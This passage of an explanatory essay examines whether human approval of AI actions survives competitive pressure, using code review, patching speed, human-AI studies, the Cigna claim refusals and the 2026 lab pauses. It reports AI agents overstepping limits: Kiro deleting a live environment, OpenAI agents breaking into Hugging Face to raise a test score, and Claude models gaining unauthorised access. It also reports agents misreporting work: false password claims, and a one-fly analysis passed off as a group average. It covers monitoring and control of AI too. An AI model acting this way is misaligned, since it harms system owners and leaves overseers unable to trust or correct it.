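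Careful review remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human review took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved because fewer pull requests went through careful review. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some pull requests.

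He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers who merged AI-written code opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, which suggests they were busier rather than repairing more mistakes. The stable merge rate is weaker evidence, since a more lenient reviewer also merges more. And developers undo only the mistakes they notice. A security flaw may stay hidden for years, and code that nobody understands causes trouble only when someone has to change it.

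By the break-even rule, the company lost little if human reviewers would have caught nothing that the AI reviewers missed. The study can't settle whether they would have, because nobody planted faults in the code, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, to see who would find them. It also can't show that competitors forced the change. The immediate pressure came from a target for the number of merged pull requests, which rewards quick approval whether or not the company has rivals.

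Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 AI-related code repositories. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, both before and after coding agents became common. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. In that sample, contributors with little previous stake in a project got AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

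Reviewers are also using AI. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Between 39 and 46 per cent used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and between 13 and 23 per cent let it comment by itself. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code may have led developers to adopt AI review, though the survey couldn't establish the cause.

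Automated review has its own version of approval fatigue. Engineers bypass checks that are slow or noisy, which limits the benefit of replacing a human approver with software. For this reason OpenAI, where software reviews every pull request, chose a reviewer that found somewhat fewer faults but raised fewer false alarms.

### Patching at the attacker's pace

A code change can usually wait a few days for a person to approve it, but a security fix may be too urgent. When someone discloses a vulnerability, a flaw that lets outsiders break into a program, defenders have to install a patch to fix it before attackers work out how to use it. AI tools have begun to write patches as well as find flaws, so human approval is becoming a larger part of the remaining delay.

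An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by cybersecurity researchers. The tracker measures the average time between a vulnerability's disclosure and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an average of an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

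The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers ignore many others. Recent averages can also be too short unless the tracker corrects for recency, because a flaw disclosed last month is counted only if it was attacked within a month. A first attack somewhere in the world doesn't mean that every company with the flaw was attacked, and the projections only extend a trend. Still, these problems probably don't fully explain a fall from a year to a day.

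A simple model shows how this makes approval delays more dangerous. If the first attack is equally likely to come at any moment, and comes after an average time *T*, the chance that it arrives during a delay *a* is 1 − e^(−*a*/*T*). Suppose a security team takes four hours to approve a patch. The chance that an attack appears during those four hours is about 0.6 per cent if the average is 30 days, 15 per cent if it is one day, and 98 per cent if it is one hour.

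Removing approval helps little unless the other steps are also fast. If testing and installing a patch takes three days and the average time to attack is one day, the chance of an attack before the patch is installed is about 96 per cent with the four-hour approval and 95 per cent without it. That company should speed up its testing before it considers removing approval.

The Cipher Brief piece argues that defenders should let software act alone in some cases. If an attacker's system can observe, decide and act without human approval, a defender who waits for a person may lose every time. Having a reviewer repeat the AI's analysis gives up most of its speed, but a reviewer who doesn't repeat it may add little protection. The piece compares reviewers who don't repeat the analysis to Microsoft's "digital escorts", American staff who formally made changes to government computer systems on behalf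 of engineers in China. The escorts often didn't understand the changes. They satisfied the rule that an American had to be involved, but they slowed the work without making it much safer.

However, an attacker whose software makes a mistake can try another target, while a defender's mistake damages the defender's own systems. A faulty patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. The Cipher Brief piece accepts that reversible and irreversible actions should be treated differently, and it limits its argument to particular decisions. A hospital might let software disconnect any office laptop that behaves strangely, since a technician can reconnect it in a few minutes, but it would want a person to decide before the software disconnected the intensive care ward.

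Larger decisions in cyber conflict are likely to stay slower. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) separates individual technical actions from the planning of operations and strategy. Many technical actions, such as scanning a network, are already so fast that AI can hardly speed them up, and attackers sometimes go slowly on purpose to avoid detection. AI could do more to speed up slow technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing patches. Operations take longer because people and institutions have to weigh their consequences. A government that discovers a foreign intruder in its networks may have to choose between expelling it, watching it and retaliating, and its diplomats and spies may disagree.

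Lohn expects these delays to last as long as people want to keep control, and thinks they might persist even if a superhuman machine made the decisions. The machine would still need to find out what the people affected wanted, which they might not have told anyone. He also warns that fear of an adversary's AI could push organisations to delegate such decisions more than real improvements in the technology do. A government could then give up control because it wrongly believed a rival had done so. Lohn describes his assessments as preliminary, and they are based on judgement rather than measurement.

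An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 fits his distinction between technical and strategic decisions. By the company's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, faster than any human team could. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take.

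No law or company policy required those attackers to keep a person in the loop. They may have done so because a mistake could expose the whole operation, and because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A few approvals over an attack that lasted hours or days would have delayed them very little.

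## Does the human approver still improve the decision?

The attackers in that campaign kept a few decisions for themselves, presumably because they thought they would make them better than Claude. Much of the dispute over human approval depends on whether people in that position do improve decisions. If they do, a firm that drops approval for speed will make more mistakes. If they don't, the firm loses no quality by dropping it and might do so even without a faster rival. Some evidence suggests that people can even make a good system's decisions worse, in which case dropping approval would make the firm's decisions both faster and more accurate.

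A human approver improves decisions if the person and the AI system together do better than the AI system alone. Many studies don't test this, because they compare the pair only with a person working alone, which shows whether AI helps people.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, selected from an initial 5,126, and produced 370 separate results. To compare different tasks, the paper expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average member of one group scores higher than about 69 per cent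 of the other group.

People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but they did 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.27 in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did 0.19 better, but with only 34 results, that gain could be chance.

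It mattered more who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team of researchers got both outcomes with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
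| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Participants did little better than chance on the hotel reviews, so they had no good way to know which of the AI's answers to overrule.

Some arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *A*, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions but spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

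*c* × (1 − *A*) > *s* × *A*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the system's mistakes and overrules a share *s* of its right decisions. If the system is 73 per cent accurate, *c* has to be at least 2.7 times *s* for her to avoid doing more harm than good. At 99 per cent, it has to be at least 99 times *s*, so a reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes still does net harm if she overrules one right decision in 150. This assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If a wrong approval deletes a database and a wrong refusal wastes a minute, a much less accurate reviewer is still worth having.

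Most of those experiments predate current AI models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, and by late October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also covered AI working alone, and in those, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall is larger than the one found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

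The newer figures have limitations. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably used models older than those of 2026. Their measure combines accuracy with other aspects of performance, including speed, so a careful but slow person could lower the score. Using the better of two measured results for comparison also slightly inflates that result, because luck helps determine which one looks better.

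These experiments also differ from an approval step. In more than 95 per cent of the 2024 results, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. An approver can usually only refuse, which limits both the good and the harm she can do. Still, Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers did involve approval, and its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

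### The ironies of automation

People who supervise a machine may do badly because supervising is a hard job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, focusing mainly on industrial plants that run continuous processes. Designers of these plants thought human operators were unreliable and automated as much of their work as possible. This left the operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which usually included taking over in an emergency.

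Automation makes people worse at this remaining job. Physical skills and knowledge both fade when people rarely use them. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system may have to take over at once, with very little of this knowledge, when the plant is behaving unusually. Bainbridge noted that the supervisors of her day had mostly learned their skills as manual operators, which their successors would never have the chance to do.

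Experiments on vigilance in the 1940s and 1950s found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a person has to check a computer whose decisions they can't verify as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more factors into account than they can. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. To let someone follow every decision, designers would have to slow the computer to a human pace and restrict it to methods a person can understand. Bainbridge described this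 conflict between speed and approval more than forty years ago, and it arises even without competition.

She didn't conclude that plants should remove their operators. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested that operators practice on simulators or take manual control for a short period in every shift. She thought the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The Army, by contrast, had trained its Patriot crews in 2003 to trust the system.

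### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

Studies have found that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other people take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. These findings show that people oversee AI badly. But these people may never have checked carefully, so we can't conclude that overseeing AI made them worse at it. An early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but they were handing over a task, not supervising an agent.

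A hospital system in North America provides better evidence for a gradual loss. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 cancer clinicians, physicists and administrators after the hospitals introduced an AI system that drafts plans for radiation treatment. Clinicians review and adjust each draft, which is close to an approval step. Planning became 15 per cent faster, and staff grew more confident. After a few months, however, one experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another participant accepted suggestions without knowing why the AI had made them.

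Ehsan and colleagues relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud. These methods are good for noticing problems that don't show up in performance figures, but they can't establish how much skill the clinicians lost or whether any patient got worse treatment. Samir Passi co-authored both this study and the position paper, so the two aren't fully independent.

The testers in Anthropic's trial blocked fewer dangerous commands as they worked through more prompts, probably because they were tired or bored rather than because they had lost expertise. A night's sleep may fix that, but lost expertise takes much longer to rebuild. A firm that mistakes lost expertise for fatigue could introduce rest breaks and wrongly think it had solved the problem.

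Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that would make the AI itself harder to oversee. Developers train models partly on whether users approve of the models' actions. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training could favour those plans, which would encourage users to skim even more. Models would then get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. The paper presents this as a possibility, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

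Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as seriously as the capabilities of agents. Their proposals include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI's, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the work without AI. Nobody would approve work that they benefit from approving. Firms could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This last idea is particularly useful because it measures the catch rate in the break-even rule, which most firms can only guess. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the same data to spy on their staff.

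They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions in quick succession that people must keep track of. This explains why adapting might be harder, but not why it would fail. A harder problem is that many of their remedies make approval slower as well as more accurate. The remedies also can't help much where even a fresh, well-trained person is worse at the task than the AI.

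### One fly for the whole group

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed people overseeing agents in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

Before a run, the team had to decide how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble the parts. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but needed more computation with the maximal one, which surprised the lead researcher, Ryo. Good instructions can prevent errors,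 but only those someone has foreseen, and an agent that needs every step spelled out saves little work.

Ryo used a simple graph to check an intermediate step in an agent's analysis, which labeled when a walking fruit fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on the graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they didn't, Ryo could see at a glance that something had gone wrong, without reading the agent's code. But the graph wouldn't reveal a subtler error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video, and the graph will still look plausible. Passi and Singh offer this as an example of monitoring, but the team didn't watch its agents continuously, so it provides little evidence about how well people can supervise a live run.

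The clearest case of scientists catching an agent's error came after a run had finished. The agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's rule was to average the data for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers inside the permitted range, and the scientists initially counted it as a success. When they reviewed its procedure, they found that it had measured one fly and used that fly's data for the whole group. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". It was right only because this fly happened to be close to the average.

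The human reviewer added something here only because they read the procedure and not just the output, and that kind of reading is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at an ordinary pace would take about half an hour.

An audit after the run doesn't delay the agent, though, so a laboratory can get this extra accuracy without approving each action, as long as someone checks the result before publication. That wouldn't work for an agent that sends payments or controls a weapon. The team was also unusually likely to find mistakes because finding them was its job, and a busy scientist who got a plausible number might have accepted it.

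### What happened in team chess

Chess has a much longer record of people working with machines that were overtaking them. In the early years of advanced chess, the human on a team made a real contribution. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website, strong players could direct an engine (a chess-playing program) to examine particular lines more deeply than it would by default, and could guide it through endgames that needed a long-term plan.

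Gwern dates the decline of the human half to around 2007, but people probably stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and have days to think about a move, which should suit people. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes its author's victory in a 1996 North American tournament, with nine more wins than losses, when computers were much weaker. The final of the 34th world correspondence championship began in December 2024. When Tani (2026) described its progress in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, players had finished 54 per cent of the games, all of them draws.

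People in that final rarely, if ever, added enough to beat an opponent with a similar engine. They may still have added something, because chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough, which would hide small differences in skill. The unfinished games may also include the ones where somebody had an advantage. One former player, answering the question *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, said that people can find mistakes in opening books and compare the strengths of several engines. A contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* claimed that teams of humans and engines find ideas that appear in no commercial engine. Neither offers a controlled match between an engine and a team that uses it. The former player also conceded that the human help takes a lot of time, so a team with any deadline could easily lose more than it gained.

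Chess may still be a poor guide to other work. The program can see everything that matters, the rules never change, and an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from a clear result each time. A winning move is also good no matter how the engine found it. In the biology laboratory, by contrast, the agent failed even though it got the right number, because it used the wrong method, and only somebody who knew the purpose of the experiment could recognize the failure.

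Some paid work, like chess, has a clear measure of success, such as how fast a program sorts a list. People probably won't keep an advantage in such work for long. But a treatment plan or a school budget has no final score that everyone accepts, and its consequences may take years to appear. An AI system could narrow the gap with people by learning from records of how experts judged earlier plans. It would then depend on the quality of those judgements, including any that tired experts made too quickly.

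### 1.2 seconds a claim

An approver can only use better judgement if she looks at the case. Cigna, an American insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, used software called PXDX to check each procedure a doctor billed against a list of diagnoses that justified it. If there was no match, the software marked the claim for refusal and a company doctor signed the decision. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds" to sign 50.

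At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 150 doctors for the two months.

Cigna had a legal reason to keep the signature, because laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A proper review could have cost more than that. If the former employees are right, having doctors sign without reading the files let Cigna issue refusals that would have been legally doubtful with no doctor involved, and kept the cost low enough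 to make them worthwhile.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but didn't explain further. In a later statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that the software only matched codes and was neither AI nor an algorithm. It said it used the process for about 50 low-cost procedures, after patients had already received them, and that most of the claims it reviewed were paid automatically. It also said that refusals came to less than 1 per cent of all its claims and that most patients paid nothing extra. These points bear on how much harm the system did, but not on how long a doctor spent on a refusal.

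Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025, a judge let part of the case go ahead and dismissed the claims for denied benefits, but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The case was still open in August 2026, with two named plaintiffs left, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

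The reviews were so short that the doctors can have added very little, but the refusals may still have been right, since a list of codes might be right nearly every time. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed against the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. This is a single case, and Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so nobody knows how many other refusals a careful review would have reversed.

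Cigna saved money on every claim it refused, so it had a reason to shorten its reviews even without competition from a faster rival. Other insurers ran similar systems, which suggests that they wanted the same savings.

### Where people still add most

The outside doctor improved the decision because he had the patient's record and time to read it, while the software had only codes. People have a similar advantage over an AI agent when they have information it lacks, such as why a customer is angry or what the laboratory will use a result for. Firms can reduce that advantage by giving the agent more of their records, but much of what people know about their work is never written down.

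People also seem to help more when they do a different part of the job instead of repeating the AI's. In the 2026 results, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better where people and AI handled separate sub-tasks. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. It might make sense for a scientist to choose the method, have the agent run the analysis, and then check that the agent used that method. Claude Code users may already work somewhat like this, since they reject plans far more often than single commands.

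Some questions have no answer until people decide on one. Rachel asked her team, "What does cheating mean to us?", and the team had to agree on an answer before it could score any agent. An insurer has to decide how many justified claims it is willing to refuse to save a given sum. An AI system can estimate the consequences of each choice, but those estimates don't settle whose interests should count for more.

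Most of these contributions come before an agent starts or after it finishes, so they delay few of its actions. But they depend on expertise that people get by doing the work. Ryo's team recognised the one-fly shortcut because they knew how to analyse flies themselves. A successor who had only read agents' summaries might well have approved it.

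## What keeps people in the loop when removing them would be faster?

Even where people improve decisions, a firm will keep consulting them only if it has a reason to wait for their answers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that firms will continue to have such reasons. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They think market forces will be the main reason people keep control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

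### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast partly on how slowly organisations have adopted AI where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to anticipate how a more complex model will fail. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

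Real-world testing takes time too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superhuman speed is irrelevant to most work. Where it matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the rest. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, rivals in most industries don't gain by being faster.

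However, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action. Like Gwern, they say that requiring this usually gives up so much of the benefit of automation that either the person starts approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They expect people to keep control mostly through audits, monitoring, automatic stops and limits on what a system can access, stepping in when needed. Their analysis excludes military AI, so it gives no reason to expect human approval of targeting decisions to last.

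The spread of coding agents fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. They wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even without regulation. Anthropic's automated check, however, went from a preview to the default for many users in under five months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that most code edits are easy to undo, but the check also covers commands that can delete a live database. Firms also don't always wait until a system is reliable before using it. Fortune (2026) reported that companies had begun pushing engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight, and that errors were accumulating.

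Other critics accept that adoption will be slow but doubt that this settles much. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant took Narayanan to be imagining a gradual path towards AI that could run a whole company without human input. If so, slow adoption would only postpone the loss of human approval, though a delay of decades would give firms and regulators time to learn which approvals are worth keeping.

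### Paying for mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that careless firms lose comes from self-driving cars. Of the four companies they compare, Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains to be seen how much its attitude to safety will hurt the company. They believe that safety contributed to success, but four companies are a small sample. Waymo also had a very rich parent company, Alphabet, which could help explain its patience and its survival.

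Liability for errors changes the break-even rule by changing how much of the loss a firm counts. If a firm pays a share λ of the harm it causes, it gains by keeping approval when

*p* × *q* × λ × *L* > *D*.

Suppose one in 200 of an AI's actions is harmful, each harmful action does £10,000 of damage, and a human reviewer catches half of them. Checking an action then saves society £25 on average. If each check costs the firm £5, the firm will keep the reviewer only if it has to pay for more than a fifth of the damage.

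How much a firm pays for the damage its AI causes depends on whether anyone can trace the damage to the firm. When a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, everybody can see whose taxi it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Social media companies have paid little for any harm, and pressure from TikTok has led its competitors to rely more on recommendations. If an AI agent gives slightly bad advice to a million people, the harm may be as hard to trace as that of a social media feed.

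Liability also rewards safety, whether or not a person approves each decision. Waymo's taxis, for example, drive with nobody at the wheel. A firm that has to pay for its errors will want to keep a person who catches them, but it has just as good a reason to replace that person with an automated check that catches more.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The break-even rule justifies much more checking for an action that could destroy something valuable than for one that is easy to undo. A firm can also review reversible actions afterwards without slowing the agent down, but it has to review irreversible ones before the agent acts.

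In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. According to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian-language news report, chief executive Sam Altman said the company wanted more safety checks because it couldn't take the model back once it was out. By contrast, OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

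Amazon restored some human review after an AI agent made a destructive change. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a service that customers use to track their costs. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting the service for 13 hours, according to Financial Times reporting quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer.

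Amazon blamed the interruption on a user's badly configured access controls and said it could have happened with any tool. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Even so, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer or whether the review applied to access for agents. If a colleague has to review each use of the live systems, Amazon has put a person back in the loop, but if the colleague reviews only the initial grant of access, which then lasts for months, the review is closer to setting limits in advance.

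Irreversibility may justify fewer human approvals over time, because engineers can make more actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing so as a way to keep control of highly automated systems. A company that backs up its database every minute has much less reason to make an agent wait for approval before editing it. But nobody can undo a missile strike, and a company can't take back a customer's private records once an agent has published them.

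### A disputed sign-off

Three months after the Kiro interruption, the Financial Times reported that Amazon was restoring human approval much more broadly. Amazon's shopping site had gone down for some users in early March 2026, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage tracker. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper had seen an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The email reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

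Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It also says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But according to Fortune (2026), an early version of a document for the meeting about the outages cited "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

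Both sides could be partly right if Treadwell proposed the sign-off and Amazon never adopted it. Amazon sells AI coding tools and has a commercial reason to play down their part in an outage, but it also knows its own rules better than a newspaper does. The peer review that followed the Kiro interruption is better evidence that Amazon restored human approval, because Amazon announced it while denying that AI was to blame.

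### A customer who insists on a person

A supplier can keep human approval because a customer demands it, even if competitors would be faster without it. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) made such a demand in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to any software function that is critical to security or safety. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or modifies, must treat it as unverified, and must record which models they used.

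The Pentagon still wanted speed when it wrote this instruction, which tells software teams to automate as much as they can and describes AI as a "significant force multiplier". The approval requirement covers only critical functions, and the instruction doesn't apply to software still in research or prototyping. Offices can also apply for exceptions.

The instruction contrasts with the targeting doctrine from April, which predicts that the armed forces may need fully autonomous systems. A change to a missile's guidance software can usually wait a day for a reviewer, and a mistake in it could affect every missile of that type, whereas a moving target may be gone in a minute. So the same organisation can have good reasons to require approval for code changes and to want to drop that requirement for firing.

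The instruction binds only the Pentagon's own offices, but they can write the requirement into their contracts with software companies. Those suppliers would then have to pay for reviewers. They could still drop human approval for other customers, so one buyer's demands wouldn't protect it across the industry. Insurers might have a wider effect if they refused to cover firms whose AI agents acted without approval, although clear public examples are hard to find.

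Customers and insurers also have to check that the person does more than sign off. The Pentagon's instruction holds both developers and their teams accountable, but when a team is responsible for a change, each member may assume someone else read it.

### Rules for every rival

Firms in many industries have competed by cutting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a firm was, and the firm didn't pay for most of the harm. These races ended once regulation made firms bear the costs of poor safety. Inspections, liability and compulsory labels can all do this. They change the payoffs in the two-by-two games, so firms don't have to trust each other.

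A rule that binds all competitors also removes the disadvantage of being slower. Speed bumps on stock exchanges do this by delaying every trader's orders. State laws that require a doctor to review certain insurance refusals add the same step for every insurer they cover. But the Cigna case suggests that insurers can comply with such a law by having doctors sign refusals quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor are not very worried about races between countries, because they expect most of the damage from accidents to be local. They compare AI to nuclear power, which countries did not race to build as they did nuclear weapons, partly because people who lived with the risk of accidents opposed it. This argument works for a hospital's diagnostic software but is weaker for an agent that can break into computers abroad, because the country that regulates the agent's developer may not be the one that suffers.

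Common rules also take a long time to make. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Until common rules exist, firms have to decide for themselves whether to slow down.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after security incidents involving their models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration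 error to gain limited internet access.

| Company | Main work it paused | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back its largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | It had resumed most of the training by 31 August |
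| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | It resumed on 1 October without internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the first two pauses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the third.

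These pauses concerned the training and testing of models, not the approval of single actions. But they bear on the claim that a firm in a race must follow its rivals or lose. Nolan (2026) calls OpenAI Anthropic's "bitter rival", yet each company slowed down without a law forcing it to. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the model it was preparing to sell, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

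OpenAI's new monitoring may be a better test of restraint than its pauses, because the burden is ongoing. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the models it watches, so a rival that skipped it could do 120 tasks with the computing power OpenAI needs for 100. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's staff. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, though an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. This puts people on the loop with a rule that favours stopping when they are unsure, which Knight Capital's staff lacked when their router went wrong.

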